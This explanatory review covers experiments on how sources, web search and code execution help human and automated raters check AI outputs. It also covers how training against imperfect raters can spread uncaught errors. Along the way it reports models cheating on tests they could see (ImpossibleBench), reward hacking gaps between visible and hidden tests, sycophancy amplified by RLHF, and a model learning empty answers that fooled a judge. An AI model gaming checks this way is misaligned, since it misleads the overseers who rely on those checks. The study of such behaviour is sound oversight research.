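Training weakens commitment further. A suspect usually doesn't know what the interviewer tends to check, whereas training adjusts a model over many ratings. If raters regularly check dates but never check quotations, training will penalize wrong dates but not invented quotations. This can happen even if the model has no information about the raters.

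Showing the model the evidence in advance is sometimes harmless. A user who asks for a summary of a report wants the summary to fit the report, so the model has to see it. Showing the evidence becomes a problem when it is only a sample of what the user cares about, such as a handful of tests for a program. A model that can see the tests can write code that passes them but fails on other inputs, so developers keep some tests hidden.

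Whether raters compare an answer with the evidence depends largely on their time, pay and instructions. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, could search the web but had little time to do it. Raters also have to use the result when a check finds nothing wrong, as Li and colleagues' practiced interviewers did when they believed every honest suspect. A rater who finds that every figure in a hesitant answer matches the source, but still marks it down for sounding unsure, has made no use of the check.

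## Experiments that give raters sources and search results

People judge factual claims more accurately when given relevant passages to read. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest measurement because it included a group that saw only the claims. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool other people, and half were false. People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. People who also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim judged 73% correctly.

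Each group had only 16 people, who each judged 20 claims, but the 14-point gain was statistically significant. Complete sources would probably have produced a larger gain, because the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest.

Another group read ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) verdict on each claim and a short explanation, both generated from the same passages. This group was 74% accurate, similar to the group with the passages, but took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. On those, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with the passages and 49% for people with no help.

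This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer or advice when one's own judgment would have been better. To show that people's own judgment would have been better, a study needs a group that works without the AI, and many studies don't have one.

Readers often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. When readers rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, but looking for contradictions tests only whether an explanation is coherent. For example, one explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave facts that supported the claim.

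People given both the passages and the explanation could also check the claims against the evidence, and they spent as long on each claim as people given only the passages. Yet when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, not significantly better than with the explanation alone. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides raised accuracy on these claims to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the single explanation had been right.

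### Help for raters who can already search

Many raters of AI outputs can already search the web, so developers also need to know what further help would add. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth. The raters in the experiments were members of the public recruited online, and they could do their own research in every condition.

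The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects word-for-word quotations from the results, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

In the first round, 475 people without AI help were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because human raters are most useful there.

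The second round compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help, eight each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw two opposing outputs. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
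| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues give the overall accuracy without help as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The table uses 67.3% because it fits the split figures. The gain from search results and quotations is then six percentage points, instead of the four it would be with 69.3%.

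Of the nine kinds of help, only the combination of search results and quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters given search results without the selected quotations were 68.7% accurate, although they spent the longest on each sentence. These raters could already run searches, so they probably needed help finding the few lines that mattered.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters on sentences the AI judged correctly, but made them much less accurate than unaided raters on sentences it misjudged. This happened even though both the tutorial and the display included a warning that the assistant made mistakes. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments side by side did not cause over-reliance, but their accuracy was only 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. These raters had about twice as much text to read as the group with the next most, and may have ignored much of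 it.

Whether showing raters the AI's verdict makes them more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the split figures in the table held for other sentences, raters who saw the full output would be more accurate than those who saw only search results and quotations once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. But this would be because they agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, so it would be of little help to a developer who wants ratings that catch the AI's mistakes.

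"Wrong" in the table refers to the fact-checker's verdict, not to the sentence it checked. Some wrong verdicts flagged accurate sentences, so the results show how raters respond to bad advice but don't give the raters' false positive rate.

### Practice and pay

By the third round, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The raters came from the same pool but had more practice at checking facts, and those without AI help were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Raters who saw the full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than raters with no help.

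The rise of about seven points between rounds is as large as the earlier gain from quotations. With practice, raters may have learned to find what the AI had been finding for them. More careful raters may also have been more likely to stay in the pool. The comparison between rounds cannot rule this out because it does not follow the same people before and after practice.

Practice also complicates Jain and colleagues' main result. They used a method they call hybridization, in which the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, this was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters from the first round and 91.3% accurate with raters who had search results and quotations. However, the aided ratings came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the third round, where both groups came from the practised pool, the figures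 were 90.3% and 90.5%. Most of the earlier difference may therefore be due to practice, which the researchers say could have contributed.

Offering a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Accuracy without AI help was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which is not a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much. In the bonus groups, search results and quotations did not significantly improve accuracy (72.4%).

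The case for showing raters evidence without a verdict is therefore stronger for avoiding over-reliance than for improving accuracy. Search results and quotations improved overall accuracy in only one of three comparisons, and that result (p = 0.023) could be chance, given that nine kinds of help were tested. But they did not cause over-reliance in the second round or the bonus test, while the reasoning and verdict caused it in both.

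### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Checking an answer against a document is a narrower task than searching the whole web. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers also had the AI write plausible but incorrect answers and mixed them in, so that on average 30% were wrong.

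One group could open the full article, another could read the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third could read an AI's explanation of the answer.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
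| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. It gives false positive rates of about 26% with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. Irons and colleagues report that people with the explanation were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups.

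This barely shows in overall accuracy, where the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Most of the answers were right, and people with the AI explanation accepted about 98% of those. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 69% with the explanation and 82% with either of the other aids. Average confidence did not reveal the problem either, since it was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group.

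The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but prompted that AI to justify the answer. The AI sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but evidently not often enough to protect readers. An honest fact-checker would probably do less harm. The result is more relevant to raters who read a model's defense of its own answer.

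People who used the short paragraphs accepted only about 84% of the right answers, compared with 91% for people with the full article. Some paragraphs may not have contained enough to confirm a right answer, and people may have rejected what they couldn't confirm. On answers that listed or summarized several points, people were significantly more accurate with the article than with the AI explanation. They also seemed more accurate with the article than with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

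Every group had some support, so this experiment can't measure how much access to a source improves accuracy. A person who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored about 70%, and it is unknown what people would have scored by judging plausibility alone. The researchers also left out articles for which people had not opened the material, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it, so the figures describe only people who looked at the evidence.

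### Who checks, and when

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people a chatbot's answers to six multiple-choice questions and let them decide whether to check the answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a Google search or open any other page, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

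Most people (87%) used a tool at least once, but this figure includes messages to the same chatbot that had given the answer. About 72% opened at least one outside page. People also tended to check either every time or never. On ordinary web pages (those without AI), 82 people looked something up for all six questions and 63 for none.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, but the odds that a person answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right.

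Yazan and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a chatbot even when they can check its answers. That is plausible, but the study had no group that worked without a chatbot, so some people who chose a wrong answer might have chosen it anyway, especially since sources disagree on the questions used.

The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy. This is only weak evidence against web search, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from work in 2001, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study that many sources call the first. Anyone who looked for a second source could easily find one that repeated the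 mistake.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. However, their own analysis gives reason to doubt that it helps. People who generally opened more AI pages did better, but each person did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. People who are good at such questions may simply be more likely to consult AI tools.

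The chatbot's tone also influenced people's choices, even when they had access to a search engine. For some participants, it opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly phrases to otherwise similar answers. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who saw a neutral version, although their accuracy was not significantly lower.

### When a search confirms the error

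Searching can make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) showed this in five experiments in which members of the American public judged whether recent news articles were true. The most common rating from a panel of professional fact-checkers served as the correct answer.

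In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging. This raised the share of false or misleading articles that people called true from about 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. In the fifth experiment, which required people to search with Google and tracked what they saw, the increase was 10.7 points.

In the other three experiments, the same people judged an article before and after searching, with rises of 6.6 to 7.1 points. One of these took place three to six months after the articles came out, long enough for fact-checks to appear, and another concerned COVID-19. These three experiments can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of a second look, but the two with randomly assigned groups found an effect in the same direction.

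Aslett and colleagues' explanation is that some searches lead into a "data void", where few reliable sources discuss the topic and unreliable ones repeat the same story. The wording of the search affects the results. For a false article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches with that full phrase returned an unreliable news site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did. More generally, when people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

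Other results from the fifth experiment fit this account. People whose search results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, but people who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to. However, the researchers did not assign search results at random, and they say this part of their evidence isn't causal. People who paste in headlines may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to mislead.

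Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, so data voids don't fully explain the effect. Part of it may be that finding other pages about a story makes people more likely to believe it, whether or not it is true. If so, searching would increase people's tendency to believe articles more than it improved their ability to tell true from false.

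Later work partly supports the proposed mechanism. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025) reanalyzes the data from Aslett and colleagues and concludes that how people search matters more than whether they search. This strengthens the case that search wording matters, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the same data. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also reports that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news, but it does not establish why. In the same experiments, people got better at telling true news from false when they could read the full article instead of just the headline and opening, and when they could see the source.

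*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a contrary result. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online. These viewers were already skeptical, and reliable pages about the videos' claims may have been easy to find. Whether searching helps probably depends on which pages the search engine has on the topic and how people word the query.

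The effect may be weaker for AI answers, because many of them concern settled facts with good sources rather than news from the past two days. It is most likely to matter when a model has repeated a popular mistake, because a rater who pastes the model's sentence into a search engine may find the pages that spread the mistake. Searching for the original question or the underlying document at least keeps the model's answer out of the query.

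### How the gains compare with those in lie detection

Background knowledge raised the accuracy of Blair, Levine and Shaw's lie-detection judges by 18 points, from 57% to 75%. Si and colleagues' passages added 14 points for people who otherwise had only the claims. Jain and colleagues' search results and quotations added six points for unpractised raters who could already search, but made no significant difference for practised ones. These gains measure different things, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much more background knowledge helps than passages or quotations.

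Judges without context in the lie-detection experiments had only the speaker's statement and behavior, while Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could search the web. The six points therefore measure how much prepared evidence helps people who can already search for their own, which should be less than it would help people who can't.

The added information also differed in quality. Blair, Levine and Shaw chose helpful background themselves, while Si and colleagues used a search program that sometimes missed necessary evidence. This could explain part of the difference between 18 points and 14.

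The same gain in percentage points can reflect different gains in skill. Raters who guess would score 50% when half of the items are false, but raters who accept everything would score 70% when only 30% are false. It is also usually harder to improve from 90% to 95% than from 55% to 60%, because the remaining items are the difficult ones. Comparing odds, the number of right judgments for each wrong one, partly corrects for these problems. Context multiplied the odds by about 2.3 in the lie-detection experiments. Si and colleagues' passages multiplied them by 1.9, and Jain and colleagues' search results and quotations by 1.3. The three gains rank in the same order as they do in percentage points, but comparing odds doesn't correct for the choice of items. Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to deceive, and Jain and colleagues used sentences on which an AI was unsure. Easier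 or harder items could change either figure.

Relevant evidence clearly helps people who have nothing else to go on, both in judging factual claims and in detecting lies. The gains on the two tasks were broadly similar in these experiments. For raters who can already search, the extra gain from prepared evidence is smaller and less certain. None of these experiments measures how much the ability to search helps those raters. Measuring that would require raters to judge the same AI answers with and without web access, assigned at random.

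## Experiments that let judges run code or use automated checks

Running a program once can show that it is wrong, but not that it is right. If a function should total an invoice at $100 but returns $90, a rater knows it is wrong without reading the code. A correct total is weaker evidence, because the function may still fail on an invoice that includes a refund.

Testers can rarely try every input, so they try a sample. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. If a program passes 100 tests drawn at random from real uses, its true failure rate is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). But people seldom pick tests at random. Raters who write their own tests, as some of Wen and colleagues' raters did, tend to try the obvious cases, which are also the ones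 the program is most likely to handle.

### Votes cast after running the code

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people compare programs by using them. A user types a request and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both, and the user can click through the results, edit the code and vote. Both results appear at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that lasted at least two rounds and in which the code ran.

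Two experienced programmers then judged 470 of these comparisons again, blind. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were over pairs in which both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently.

The two programmers also ran the code, so their agreement shows that people who run the same programs usually reach the same verdict. Running the code probably helped the voters judge it, since Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often misjudged code they had only read. The size of that benefit is unknown because no group voted without running the code.

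In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, users interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to see whether a page looks good and a button responds, but hardly long enough to try unusual inputs. Users who run a program can still judge it by appearance, and could vote for an application with a polished screen even if it loses their data.

### Automated judges with and without execution

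Zhuo and colleagues made this comparison for automated judges in a benchmark called BigCodeReward. Fifteen models predicted the human votes twice, first from the conversation and code alone, and then with execution results such as text output or screenshots. Each time, they could choose either program or a tie. The table shows five of the fifteen models.

| Automated judge | Agreement with human votes, code only | With execution results |
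|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen judges improved by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and two got worse. The median change was a gain of 5.3 points. Both judges that got worse belong to the InternVL3 family, and Zhuo and colleagues suspect that these models are unreliable at handling images and text together. The gains were largest for diagrams, whose code gives little idea of what the picture will look like. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 55.0% to 71.8% on them.

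These percentages measure agreement with voters who had seen the programs run, so part of the gain may come from showing the judge the same attractive screen that appealed to the voters. The judges also saw only a screenshot of an application's opening screen, which can't show whether the buttons work. To test whether execution makes a judge more accurate, researchers need pairs of answers in which one is known to be right.

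### Pairs with a known right answer

Findeis and colleagues built pairs of this kind and used them to test an automated judge with tools. A language model first selects any tools that would help assess the two answers. If it selects none, the system uses an ordinary automated judge. Otherwise, the system can search the web for each separate fact, run code in an interpreter that can also write extra tests, or use a version of the interpreter set up for mathematics. A language model then picks the better answer using the tools' results and the answers themselves.

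| Task | Source of the wrong answers | Right choices without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short prompt | Researchers inserted errors | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | Researchers inserted errors | 78% | 80% |
| Hard code, detailed prompt | GPT-4's failed solutions | 38% | 72% |
| Hard arithmetic problems | GPT-4o's wrong solutions | Above or below the tool-using judge, depending on the prompt and model | About 56% |
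| Easy code | An existing benchmark | Above 97% for GPT-4-class judges | Up to 9 points lower |

The result for hard code looks like the strongest evidence for letting judges run programs, but the starting accuracy of 38% is oddly low, since random guessing would be right half the time. The judges without tools were right only 26% to 42% of the time, so they must have consistently preferred something about the wrong programs.

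The way the researchers built the pairs suggests what misled the judges. The right program in each pair was an existing reference solution to a competition problem. The wrong one came from GPT-4, which the researchers ran until they had a failing solution to each of the 310 problems, so every program in GPT-4's style was wrong. The judges were also OpenAI models, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that they may have favored writing that resembled their own. Without running the programs, the judges had to rely largely on surface cues, which favored the wrong answer in these pairs.

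Running the code removed most of that disadvantage, and even a judge built on the much weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%. But the 34-point gain in the table partly reflects how misleading style was in this set. If the same model had written both programs, the judges would probably have started near 50% or above and gained less from running the code. The final 72% is more useful than the gain, because it shows that a judge able to run code still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs.

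For factual answers, the choice of prompt mattered almost as much as the search tool. With the detailed prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the other two. This raised a GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 78% without outside evidence, and adding search raised it only two more points. The judge was relying on its own knowledge, much as people in lie-detection experiments use background knowledge. Writing its own answer first should help least when the judge has the same fact wrong as the model it is judging.

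Three human annotators also judged the factual pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose one of the answers, they were right 76.8% of the time. The best tool-using judges did better.

Tools helped little on the 116 hard arithmetic problems, where the detailed prompt alone beat every version of the judge with tools. The tool-using judge did better on a different set of mathematics problems. On easy code, judges without tools were nearly always right, so tools had little room to improve the score, and mistakes in running the programs could lower it. Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases that the judge got wrong on tasks its tools weren't meant for. In nine, it had picked the wrong tool, for example by checking an answer's facts when the question was whether the model should have refused the request. In 18, it was wrong both with and without tools.

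### Hidden tests as late disclosure

Hidden tests are the closest equivalent in coding to the late disclosure of evidence in SUE interviews, and visible tests resemble early disclosure. With hidden tests, the model has to finish its program before it gets any information about how the program will be checked.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much models' cheating depends on whether they can see the tests. The researchers changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to put the instructions first. No program can both follow the instructions and pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. On tasks drawn from large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when a single expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with a single wrong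 result, it passed 2.9%. When the researchers hid the tests for the large projects, the models' cheating rates fell to nearly zero.

These figures show that a passing result means much less when the model could see the tests, but they don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which a program can pass without cheating.

Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the original, unaltered tasks. The comparison with interviews doesn't hold here, because an innocent suspect can describe his day without seeing the evidence, but an honest programmer often learns from the tests what the instructions left out. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. A model that can't see such a test may fail it by not guessing an unstated requirement. In ImpossibleBench, letting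 models read the tests but not alter them restored their performance on the original tasks, though it didn't stop all of the cheating.

Clearer instructions also reduced cheating. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. In the large projects, giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Detecting cheating afterwards was less reliable. Automated judges that read a record of the model's work caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems, but only 42–65% in the large projects.

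A later benchmark uses ordinary tasks that a good program can complete. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written instructions require the combinations, and for every task the researchers had a reference program that passes both sets. They measured the difference:

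gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes every visible test but only 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 points between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The gap also tended to grow with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which describes the worst cases, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Features can interact in many more ways in a larger program, and tests of single features miss those interactions.

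Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent earned a high score without doing what the score should measure. That label is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of visible and hidden tests, cautions that passing one set and failing the other is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent that tried to build the whole database and made a mistake would produce the same gap. The cause hardly matters to a rater who sees only the visible tests, because a faulty program has passed them either way.

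### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

Even good tests may miss things that matter to the people who will maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores models on real software problems by running tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) covered only 18 problems and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

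Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

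Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else, errors that better tests might have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Patches that failed the tests were seldom valid. When maintainers reviewed them, they found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. They rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had accepted, and they couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so they may have misjudged how some patches behaved. The models also had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may be different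 today.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote the criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the code, and a solution that has any of these faults scores zero. The grading combines tests with limits on which files may change and a language model's review of the style. It also runs the AI's own tests on the original, unrepaired program, where they have to fail, because a test that passes with or without the fault can't detect it.

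One task asks for a single function that handles every warning message. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the intended solution, but if a maintainer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. No test of the program's current output would find this flaw, which counts as a blocker under the criteria.

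Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because solutions can earn partial credit for quality, these scores don't measure the share of solutions that maintainers would accept, and they can't be compared directly with METR's figures.

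Some choices between working programs have no right answer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in features such as readability or the number of comments. In one pair, two programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers differ only in their comments. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while two preferred the sparsely commented one. Running the programs can't settle which is better because they produce identical results.

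### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a check can cover every case at once. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated axioms or from results it has already checked. The theorem has to be written in an unambiguous formal language. If Lean accepts a proof that every even number has some property, the claim holds for all even numbers without anyone having to test them one by one. A rater doesn't have to follow the argument, and a confident tone or an elegant layout can't get a faulty proof accepted.

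A formal theorem can also be shown to the model in full, because the only way to pass the checker, unless it has a bug, is to prove the theorem. Tests lack this protection, since a model that sees ten tests can write a program that handles only those ten inputs.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, which may not be the theorem somebody wanted. Suppose a developer asks for proof that a sorting program works, and the formal statement says only that the program's output is always in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that condition, so Lean will correctly accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with what the developer meant and make sure that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. This usually takes far less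 reading than going through the proof itself, but the reader has to understand both the formal language and the purpose of the program.

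## Training experiments: models optimised against raters who can check

Most of the experiments so far measured how well people and automated judges check outputs from models that weren't trained to pass those checks. In RLHF, the ratings also change the model, so the errors raters miss affect the outputs they see later. This can make a check much less useful even if raters are just as careful as before.

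### How training selects for missed errors

Suppose a model produces 100 wrong outputs (all numbers in this example are invented). Seventy contain errors that are easy to check, such as wrong dates, and raters with a search engine catch 90% of them. The other 30 contain errors that are hard to check, such as a slanted summary of a real source, and the same raters catch 20%.

| Kind of error | Wrong outputs | Caught | Approved | Share of wrong outputs after training |
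|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 70 | 63 | 7 | 23% |
| Hard to check | 30 | 6 | 24 | 77% |
| All | 100 | 69 | 31 | 100% |

Suppose that training makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it. Hard-to-check errors received 24 of the 31 approvals, so after training they would make up 77% of wrong outputs. The same raters with the same search engine would then catch about 36% of wrong outputs (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), down from 69%. After another round of training, the raters would catch about 22%.

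The search engine also helps raters less after training. If raters without one catch 30% of the easy-to-check errors and 20% of the others, searching raises the catch rate from 27% to 69% before training, but only from 22% to 36% afterwards. An experiment on outputs from before training would therefore find a benefit of 42 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the trained model.

Checking has still done some good. If the model also produced 100 correct outputs and raters approved them all, the share of outputs that are wrong would fall from 50% to 24%, though the remaining errors would be harder to catch. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse, and it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

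The calculation assumes that raters keep checking the same way, that the reward matches their verdicts, and that training only makes existing outputs more or less common. The catch rate recovers if raters learn to recognize errors they used to miss, and falls further if the model learns new ways to get errors past them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the argument for an idealized form of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward r:

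new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is the strength of the training. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for outputs with the trait than for outputs without it. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, but the proof works for any trait, including errors that raters tend to miss. Under strong training, a trait that gets less reward on average can still spread if a few outputs with the trait get extremely high rewards. In this idealized form, training can't spread a trait that the model never showed before training.

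### Which missed errors spread

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) consider a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Ideal training against such a checker removes the rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones in their original proportions, so a wrong answer that passes does not become more common relative to the right one. The paper shows that actual training can depart from this ideal in either direction.

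A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward on one question affects its answers to others. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the answers that passed were wrong.

When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut the share of accepted wrong answers to 2.5%, because the model lost reward whenever it gave the same answer to any of the other problems. When the checker accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% after training, but the results varied widely, and five of the ten runs ended below the starting level. With larger training steps, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

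This suggests that a habit raters share does more damage than an isolated mistake. A model has little reason to repeat a wrong date that one rater accepted, but if raters generally trust anything in quotation marks, it is rewarded for inventing quotations on every topic. This is only a hypothesis about raters, because the evidence comes from two-digit answers rather than essays. Li, Pandey and Chen also found that two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors could leave the model's final accuracy as much as 38 points apart, so counting a checker's mistakes is a poor way to decide which ones to fix.

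A weakness also matters only if the model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers in training, describes one experiment in which leaky software tests inflated the training score but did not affect accuracy on separate tests. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which an automated judge accepted. A trial of the judge on ordinary answers before training might never have included an empty one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, concludes, in line with the invented example, that agreement rates overstate a checker's value for training when they are measured on outputs that were not optimised against it.

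### A test on people with the passage or the code

The best-known test with human raters is the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. They distinguish three rewards:

- **The true reward** is whether an output is correct.
- **The human reward** is whether a rater with limited time judges it correct.
- **The training reward** is an automatic stand-in for the rater.

Training directly raises only the automatic score. The experiment tested whether correctness would rise with it, or only people's approval.

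A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder, a model of the same size, wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

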